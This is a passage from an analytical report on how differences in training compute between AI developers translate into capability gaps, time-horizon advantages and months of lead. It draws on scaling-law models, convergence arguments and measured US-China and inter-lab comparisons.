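The last column assumes that the error rate is inversely proportional to the time horizon. On that assumption, a leader with ten times the compute succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 37% for the follower. That is a big advantage, though the follower can still sometimes do the task.

Real time horizons may rise faster than the simple model predicts because AI models can correct their mistakes. Suppose a task fails only if the AI model makes an error, misses it when checking, and misses it again when testing the result. If the probability of each of these falls as reducible loss does, the probability that all three happen falls with an exponent of 3 × 0.155, or 0.465. This is close to the measured value, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

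Another possible reason is that the errors that matter in a task fall faster than the average error on text. The early reports of jumps support this. If the loss on each digit followed average reducible loss, ten times the compute would raise an all-or-nothing score from 1% to only 4%, which is too small a rise to have been called emergence.

The time-horizon scale can also produce a jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside this range. A model therefore needs little extra ability to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Whitfill and colleagues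 compared old models that probably had time horizons of minutes, so their exponent may be too high for tasks that take hours or days.

Uncertainty about how long people need for each task matters less when comparing a leader with a follower. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move both horizons together, and it changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%.

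The time horizon of AI models is growing much faster than compute can explain. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in these measurements, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. With an exponent of 0.454, compute alone would have to grow about 160-fold a year to produce this. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, which would only double the time horizon.

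Better methods and more reasoning at the time of use must therefore account for most of the recent growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training uses a sizable fraction of compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Differences between developers can also hide the effect of a compute ratio. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-5.2 had one of about 5.9 hours. METR added both models to its results in the same month. With the exponent of 0.454, it would take almost five times the compute to produce that gap.

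### When a compute ratio spans a jump

When an ability appears suddenly as compute grows, the leader can temporarily have an ability that the follower lacks, instead of just performing better. Even twice the follower's compute can be enough if the ability appears at a scale between the two. How long the leader is the only one with the ability depends on how fast the follower catches up.

Suppose an important ability will appear somewhere within the next hundredfold increase over the follower's compute, and each doubling along the way is equally likely to bring it. A leader with twice the follower's compute then has a 15% chance of already having the ability. The chance is 27% with 3.5 times the compute and 50% with 10 times. The chance of having the ability therefore still grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, even though the ability is all or nothing.

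If several such abilities lie ahead, the leader is more likely to have at least one that the follower lacks. With five that appear independently, the chance rises to 56% at 2 to 1, 79% at 3.5 to 1 and 97% at 10 to 1. A leader can thus be fairly confident of such an advantage without knowing which ability it will be. For a government that wants a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, the lower figures for a single ability apply.

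The leader may not recognise the ability when it appears, either. Wei and colleagues point out that developers don't train for most emergent abilities and probably don't know all the tasks their models can do. An ability can also disappear suddenly. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on fewer or weaker chips. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes points beyond which further compression makes performance collapse, and larger models can be compressed more before this happens. A follower short of chips could therefore train a model that has the ability and then lose the ability by compressing the model for wide use.

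## Whether the gap closes or lasts as both sides grow

A compute ratio gives the gap between two models at one moment. The gap may then close, hold or widen as chips get cheaper, methods improve and budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues argue that it will close, even if the leader's spending keeps growing much faster than the follower's. If they are right, even an overwhelming share of the world's compute gives only a temporary advantage.

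### A fixed budget against a growing one

In their model, the follower's training budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's starts at $1,000 and grows by a factor of 3.57 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of *a* = 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 a year, and the leader's by *b* = 3.9 × 3.57 ≈ 14.

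Under the scaling law with exponent *α*, the difference between their losses after *t* years is

gap = *A* · *C*₀^(−*α*) · (*a*^(−*αt*) − *b*^(−*αt*)).

*C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP. The floor cancels out because it is the same for both models. With an exponent of 0.155, the formula gives:

| Years | Leader's budget ÷ follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
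|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 220 |

The gap grows at first because the leader's loss falls faster. But it can never be larger than the follower's reducible loss, which the shared improvements cut by 19% every year. Eventually the leader has almost no reducible loss left while the follower is still improving, so the gap narrows.

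Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

*t* = ln(ln *b* / ln *a*) / (*α* · ln(*b*/*a*)).

In the model, the leaders' advantage over a follower with a fixed budget peaks after 3.3 years with the exponent of 0.155, and after 5.6 years with the 0.093 measured on small models. Kaplan's older exponent of 0.057 gives about 9 years, which Gundlach and colleagues round to 10. These years are counted from when the follower's budget was still enough to train a leading model, which for $1,000 was 2017. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over anyone with that budget would peak in the early to mid-2020s.

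The last column of the table comes from the test with an ideal observer. For each token, the observer divides one model's probability by the other's, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios until the total clearly favours one model. As the gap in loss shrinks, each token provides less evidence, so the observer has to read more. Specialised text would reveal the better model sooner than ordinary text.

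The gap between the same models closes when measured as the difference in their losses, but widens when measured as the ratio of their reducible losses or as the follower's delay in years. The leader's reducible loss is 52% of the follower's when the difference peaks, but only 14% after ten years. The follower takes almost six years to match the leader's third-year model, and more than nineteen to match the leader's tenth-year model.

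### What the market data show

In this framework, people who only want to use a model catch up much faster than people who train their own. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under Hoffmann's rule, training compute grows with the square of model size, so this is like getting 81 times the training compute each year, while the leader's raw compute grows only fivefold. Before long the user can afford the leader's best model, and the gap closes for anyone the leader is willing to sell to.

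They checked this against commercial models and called the data inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best model at any price. But when they used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. The largest gap on MMLU-Pro appeared in 2023 and 2024, which their training model does not predict.

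They also doubt that the argument covers everything a model can learn. It assumes that models are approaching a fixed target, the distribution of human text, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach them things no human has written. A tiny difference in average loss can also come with a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them.

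### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, the same three researchers helped to correct their own conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap closes depends on the measure of performance. They consider any measure *P*(*C*) that never falls as compute grows, and let the leader's effective compute grow by a larger factor each year than the follower's, so that *b* > *a* > 1. They then ask whether the gap

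*P*(*b*^*t* · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* · *C*₀)

eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has a ceiling, it always does, because both sides keep rising towards a common limit. If the measure has no ceiling and grows in a reasonably regular way, the gap closes only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth of compute. The logarithms of the two sides' compute are *t* · log *b* and *t* · log *a*, each plus a constant. Both grow linearly, so their ratio approaches log *b* / log *a*. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, which also approaches a constant. A measure equal to log log *C* is therefore on the boundary between measures whose gap closes and those whose gap keeps growing.

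Log log *C* grows very slowly. It rises by the same amount each time compute is squared, so going from 10^10 to 10^20 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^20 to 10^40. Almost any unbounded measure that people use for AI grows faster. Altman's rule, for example, makes intelligence proportional to log *C*. With the growth rates above, the leader gains another 1.8 doublings of compute on the follower every year, so under Altman's rule its advantage in points grows without limit.

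Percent correct has a ceiling, so the gap on any fixed test closes. But an engineer may prefer to count the *nines* of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines has no limit, and neither does time horizon. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the nines rise with the logarithm of compute and the leader pulls further ahead indefinitely.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once cheap models nearly always get these pieces right, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and so benefits from every improvement in the best models. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only needs to beat humans gains nothing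 from a supercomputer.

But a gap that grows for ever can still grow very slowly. With an exponent of 0.155, the leader gains 0.086 nines on the follower each year. The leader would need almost twelve years to get a whole nine ahead, and by then it would be spending nearly three million times as much. The theorem establishes whether the gap grows in the long run, but not how large it will be at any date that matters to a government.

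The theorem also assumes that the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. That suits a comparison between OpenAI and a university laboratory better than one between the United States and China, which are both expanding quickly. If the compute ratio stays at *r*, the gap is roughly ln *r* times the slope of the measure against ln *C*, and the boundary moves from log log *C* to log *C*. The two cases compare as follows:

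| Measure | Leader's compute grows faster | Compute ratio stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Gap rises, then closes | Gap closes from the start |
| Percent correct on a fixed test | Gap rises, then closes | Gap rises, then closes |
| Log-odds, nines, ECI points | Gap keeps growing | Gap stays the same |
| Time horizon in hours | Gap keeps growing | Gap keeps growing, but the ratio stays the same |

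If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both sides' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the gap in loss starts at 0.043 and shrinks by a third every year, to 0.013 after three years. Over the same three years, the leader stays about nine ECI points ahead, and its time horizon stays about 2.8 times as long as the follower's. The leader's model can do tasks of almost three hours when the follower's can do one-hour tasks, and 28-hour tasks when the follower's reaches ten hours. Someone who looked only at loss would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up.

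### Two outcomes from one trend

Fogelson and colleagues also get both outcomes from one set of assumptions. They start the leader and the follower at GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's 50% time horizon then doubles every seven months, which is METR's older estimate. The follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, because it gets the shared improvements but doesn't increase its spending.

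Measured in hours, the gap grows rapidly. By March 2028 the leader's time horizon is about 37 hours and the follower's is 2.6 hours. Five years later they are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours.

The same two curves also give each side's chance of success on a task of fixed length, and there the gap rises and then falls. The first three rows below follow from the published code, and the last extends the calculation to a working week:

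| Length of task | When the gap is widest | Leader's advantage at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Start of 2025 | 10 percentage points |
| 1 hour | Late 2026 | 34 points |
| 4 hours | Start of 2028 | 47 points |
| 40 hours | 2030 | 66 points |

On longer tasks, the gap peaks later and gets wider. By the time the follower can do one-hour tasks reliably, the leader has opened a larger gap on tasks that take a day or a week. The follower can catch up if the contest depends on a task of fixed length, such as writing a convincing phishing email, but not if longer tasks keep bringing new advantages.

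Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and the best models have already improved faster than the curves assume. The trend puts the leader's time horizon at about seven and a half hours in November 2026, but METR's measurements for that date put the best models at about a working week. If followers speed up in the same proportion as the leader, every peak will come sooner.

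### Wider access and new capabilities at the top

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of the falling cost of AI performance. Through the *access effect*, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Through the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance, including for those with the largest budgets. Wider access to AI therefore does not by itself mean that the leaders are losing their advantage.

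The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price of using models has also fallen quickly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that OpenAI launched in July 2026, with GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work. It did worse on most of the other tests, and scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82% on one test of recall from long documents.

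To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability X. As costs fall, the company gets X, and then the individual does. By then, the same fall in costs has let the large investor train models with capabilities well beyond X. The large investor is always the first to get a new capability, even though each one eventually spreads to everyone.

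This order no longer holds if performance reaches a ceiling. The performance effect then stops helping the leader, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress was of little use. A ceiling can be practical as well as technical. If an application only has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands, a model that also understands rare words adds nothing.

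Politically, it matters whether an ability is dangerous as soon as someone has it or gives an advantage only to whoever is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues put some abilities in the first group, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Export controls can delay a rival's access to these abilities but can't prevent it forever if the rival's effective compute keeps growing. Controls can maintain a lasting gap where performance has no useful limit.

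### How well the assumptions hold

For the gap to close, the follower needs the same improvements as the leader. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies also design their own chips and use them first. Ideas still spread when staff change employers or other researchers rediscover them, but that takes time.

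The model's result depends heavily on how much of the progress the follower shares. If the follower gets the better hardware but none of the better algorithms, the gap in loss peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then closes extremely slowly, because the follower's reducible loss falls by only 5% a year. Fogelson and colleagues are right that any shared progress eventually brings convergence on a bounded measure, but with so little of it, convergence takes decades.

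The speed of shared progress matters less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better algorithms have brought a two- to sixfold gain each year. If both sides get the full gain, the peak comes after 4.1 years when the yearly gain is twofold and after 2.4 years when it is sixfold.

Spending cannot keep diverging for long either. A leader that starts with $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year spends about $340 million in the tenth year and $110 trillion in the twentieth, which is roughly the annual output of the world economy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030, but experts disagree about what happens afterwards.

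If the leader's spending stops growing, the compute ratio becomes fixed. The gap on an unbounded measure like ECI points then stops growing but doesn't disappear. Gundlach and colleagues find that a halt after five years makes little difference to the gap in loss, because by then extra compute reduces the leader's loss very little. Fogelson and colleagues suggest watching revenue, since a company can keep increasing its compute only if the resulting models bring in enough money to pay for it.

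Pilz and colleagues think that rising investment will widen the leaders' advantage for at least the near future, and the gap also widens in the early years of the convergence model. Even when measured by loss, which favours the follower, the gap grows for more than three years and takes almost six more to fall to half its peak. That is longer than most governments stay in office. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", because regulators have only a few organisations to supervise. They add that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power. If the group uses that power to change a constitution or disable a rival's defences, later convergence may not undo the result.

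### Whether value rises faster than intelligence

Altman's third claim in *Three Observations* is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". If he is right, it matters whether a lead is measured in intelligence or in value. Each doubling of resources adds *k* points of intelligence. If each of these steps also doubled the value, value would be exponential in intelligence and proportional to resources. In super-exponential growth the multiplier itself keeps rising, so one step might double the value, the next multiply it by four and the one after that by eight.

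If this were true, logarithmic returns would not reduce a follower's disadvantage. A leader with a constant 2-to-1 compute ratio is always one step ahead, and each step would be worth more than the last. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He offers no data for the claim.

The growth of time horizon partly supports Altman's claim. If a model's value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can finish, the exponent of 0.454 from Whitfill and colleagues means that each doubling of compute raises its value by 37%. Value is then exponential in Altman's points, but the multiplier is constant, and value grows more slowly than compute.

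Direct measurements of people's work show much smaller gains. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks to do with either no AI or one of 13 models. Having a model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. But a tenfold increase in the model's training compute shortened the work by only about 6%, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. An earlier trial with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found a clearer gain of 16% in earnings per minute for each tenfold increase in compute.

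The quality of the work helps explain the small effect. When the models worked alone on analytical tasks, ten times the compute raised the average grade by half a point on a seven-point scale. The best models scored above 6, while unassisted professionals averaged 3.5. Yet professionals who worked with a model scored about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong. They improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. The human users limited the quality of the final work, so a leader with a better model would have gained almost nothing in quality. The tasks took under an hour and the participants used a simple chatbot, so the result may not apply to agents that work alone for days.

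Buyers care a great deal about small differences between models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. They found that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share of use by about fifteen. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the same marketplace, also finds that many users will pay more for quality.

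This is the best evidence that value rises steeply with capability, but it concerns the seller's position relative to competitors. A model can win customers from a slightly weaker rival without adding much to the economy. Zhang and colleagues also assumed the exponential shape when they fitted their demand model. The advantage is brief too, since a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, mostly lost to newer models from other companies. A developer may therefore have to keep investing just to keep its customers, even if Altman is wrong about the value to society.

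How fast a model loses its share depends on what it is used for. A model loses half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but its share in translation doesn't decline. A plausible reason is that older models already translate well enough for most buyers, whereas programmers can always give a better model a harder job.

The total value of greater intelligence also depends on how many useful tasks are just beyond what today's models can do, and nobody knows that number. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, prompted a discussion of this point. Its author suggests that the first minds able to solve problems at a new level of difficulty will find many easy gains, and that the value will drop once others can solve them too. Under this account, a leader can profit permanently from a temporary lead if the gains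 are available only to the first to arrive.

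## Converting a compute ratio into months of lead

The length of a temporary lead can be calculated from the compute ratio and the speed of the whole field. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* every year, and the leader has *r* times the follower's compute. The leader was at the follower's present level *t* years ago, where *g*^*t* = *r*. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

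*t* = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*).

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. With fivefold growth, a 10-to-1 compute ratio converts to a lead of ln(10)/ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

Because methods improve, the growth factor *g* should be that of effective compute, which counts gains from better methods as well as added FLOP. The follower trains today's model with today's methods, so it can match an older model on which the leader spent more FLOP. If compute grows fivefold each year and better methods bring both sides a further threefold gain, *g* is 5 × 3 = 15, and the lag at a compute ratio of 10 to 1 falls to 10 months.

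| Compute ratio | Compute alone (*g* = 5) | With shared methods (*g* = 15) | Slow case (*g* = 8) | Fast case (*g* = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 9 months | 6 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months | 13 months | 8 months |

The slow case combines fourfold growth in compute with a twofold gain from methods, and the fast case combines fivefold growth with a sixfold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range for methods as two- to sixfold.

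When *g* is 15, each doubling of the ratio adds about three months to the lead, however large the ratio already is. A lead of two years would take 225 times the follower's compute.

The follower may also get new methods late. If methods improve threefold a year and reach the follower after a delay of *d* years, the lag becomes

*t* = (ln(*r*) + *d* · ln(3)) / ln(*g*).

A six-month delay adds about 2.4 months to the lag at any compute ratio. It adds less than six because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

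The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check on these figures. The three ratios correspond to about 3, 5 and 9 points on the index, and the top score rises by about 14 points a year. Dividing the points by that rate gives lags of 2.6, 4.3 and 7.7 months, close to the fast case. The top score has risen as fast as it would have if effective compute had grown more than 30-fold a year, probably because reasoning models brought an unusually large gain.

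### Shorter lags, more valuable months

When the field speeds up, a follower's lag in months shrinks even if the gap in capability stays the same. For example, in May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was 3 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's scale, and it had not quite matched the first GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was also 3 points behind the best American model, OpenAI's o1. But o1 was only a month old, and R1 had already passed o1-mini, which was four months old.

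The faster the field moves, the larger the capability gap that each month of lead represents. A seven-month lead was equivalent to 3.5 points on the index at the slower pace of models without reasoning, and is equivalent to 8 points at a pace of 14 points a year. On METR's older trend, a developer seven months ahead had models that could complete tasks twice as long as its rival's could. On the newer trend, the tasks are almost four times as long.

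The pace may have risen again. The record score on the index rose by 12 points between June and November 2026, about twice the average rate. If a follower had stayed six months behind throughout, its gap in points would have doubled. A fall in China's lag from a year to six months could therefore mean that Chinese models got closer in points or that American models improved faster.

The formula so far measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. But if the follower's grows only sixfold a year while the leader's grows 15-fold, a 10-to-1 ratio means a backward-looking gap of 10 months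 and a forward-looking gap of 15. The forward-looking gap matters more to a government deciding how long it can rely on an advantage, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

### Published conversions

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation. A lead of that length implies that compute grows by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, which fits raw compute better than effective compute. This is slightly at odds with Alexander's view, in the same post, that each country's technical advances soon reach the other, which would shorten the lead to 10 months.

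The formula can convert the post's policy examples into time. Alexander estimates that the AI safety laws under discussion in late 2025 would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which might lower a compute ratio from 10 to 9.8. With *g* at 15, that would shorten America's lead by about three days. Chip exports matter far more. The post cites a projection by the Institute for Progress in which America adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and only about twice as much if Washington allows sales of advanced chips. If those ratios lasted long enough to become the ratios of the countries' total compute stocks, the lead would be 15 months in the first case and 3 in the second.

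In AI Futures Project's scenario, the compute ratio between the leading projects is 1.5 to 2. The formula converts this into a lead of two to three months, somewhat less than the three to six months AI Futures Project forecasts through 2028. A six-month lead would require China to get new methods seven to ten months late. That delay seems long, given AI Futures Project's own view that rivals learn each other's methods by hiring researchers, reading papers and talking to the models.

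The largest figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months, comes from *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the AI developer Anthropic published in May. It argues that America and its allies may be able to lock in this lead if they stop chip smuggling and China's use of foreign data centres, and curb *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper cites a study in which tighter controls give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

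With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of 11 months. The lead reaches 12 months if Chinese developers get new methods three months late, and 24 only if they get them almost three years late. Compute alone could therefore plausibly explain a 12-month lead, but not a 24-month one. Anthropic argues that extra compute also speeds up the search for better methods, so the lead compounds.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it proposes, since tighter export controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI would all help it against Chinese competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company was still pressing for tighter controls. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its estimate wrong, but it published no calculation that others could check.

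| Source | Compute ratio | Lead in months | Formula, *g* = 15 | Formula, *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1.5 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Freedom Frequency (Dan Wang) | 7 | 6 to 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 12 to 24 | 10 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 12 to 24 | 11 | 18 |

Wang describes the present and doesn't offer a rule for converting one figure into the other, but the two fit the formula well.

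### Measured gaps between China and the United States

Every model at the top of the capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months up to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has put the gap at 8 months.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take seven months. The two figures differ partly because the top score rose faster, at about 18 points a year, between December 2025 and April 2026. Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released. The gap in months is measured from the first closed model at the same level, while the gap in points is measured from the best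 closed model now, which may be very recent.

Kimi K3 shows how much the method matters. The Chinese company Moonshot announced this model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. On 35 tests selected by Moonshot, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of these tests covered vision or agentic work, and that none covered cyberattacks, biology or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

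scaling01 then measured the lag on two indices. One was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. The other was Epoch AI's index, with a preliminary score for Kimi K3.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K3 or of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 months |
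| Epoch AI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI, time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The last row is a forward-looking gap, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. A buyer who wants a coding assistant might reasonably use the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's is better for measuring a lead over a wide range of abilities, because it accounts for the difficulty of each test.

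Even on one index, the scores are too uncertain to fix the lag to within a month. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Based on when an American model first reached each of those scores, the lag is 4.4 months, with a range from 2.8 to 7.1. Revisions to the scores can also change a model's lag. Meta's Muse Spark was two months behind the leading model in the scores Epoch AI used in its study of open models, but almost five months behind in those from September 2026.

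Estimates from November 2026 cover a similar range. In October, researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated their lag at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They expected it to reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The "up to nine" in Ahmed's headline repeats this figure, so it isn't separate evidence.

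### The same gap in percent

Other reports describe the gap as a few percent. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in Arena votes in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model by 2.7%.

That is about 39 Elo points, which means voters would have a real but small preference for the American model, choosing it 56% of the time. People choose GPT-5 over its cheaper mini version just as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

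The percentage has no meaning of its own because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave each predicted vote unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. The top rating was about 1,406 in February 2025 and rose by roughly 7.5 points a month over the next 13 months. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress.

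So 2.7% and five months can describe the same gap. The Arena figures don't show steady convergence either, since the best Chinese model had been only 0.4% behind in February 2025.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Chinese state-owned newspaper must have used a measure other than Arena, where the gap had already been much lower. Almost any two leading models will be a few percent apart on a scale of this kind. Kimi K3, for example, scores 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 5 points. That is equivalent to 4.4 months at the average pace, or to the effect of having about 3.5 times the compute.

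### Gaps between laboratories

Several laboratories in the country with the most compute trail by as much as the Chinese ones. Each lag below is the time between a model's release and that of the first model to score at least as high, in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Best recent model | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
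| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.3 | 6.2 |

The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, were much closer to each other. In November 2025, Anthropic's best model roughly matched one that OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier. By February 2026 Anthropic was two months behind, and in June its Claude Fable 5 took first place by less than a point.

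Compute explains little of the recent gaps between AI labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 times as many chips as Meta Superintelligence Labs and 1.1 times as many as Google DeepMind, measured in H100 equivalents. The formula converts these ratios to lags of two and a half months for Meta and less than half a month for Google. The measured lags were both more than five months, though Google's is probably too high because it is based on Flash, Google's line of smaller models. Anthropic took the lead with fewer chips than OpenAI.

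The formula is more accurate when the ratio is large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, so the formula predicts that each would be more than ten months behind. In June 2026, MiniMax's M3 was 9.8 months behind and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that differences in efficiency between individual models can outweigh a small compute ratio.

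### Catching up by copying methods

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might close the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't narrow the lead, because testing ideas takes compute and the leader can run more experiments. The leader can also pay higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Reasoning models, the biggest recent advance, came from OpenAI. Still, a shortage of compute may push researchers towards risky ideas that save a lot of it, while a leader may avoid such risks because it has more to lose from a failed run.

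Copying an AI capability is faster than inventing it. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, working from few public details. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a very rough guess for o1 is ten times as much.

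Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three more months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. The leader can also copy the follower, especially when the follower publishes its weights. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute.

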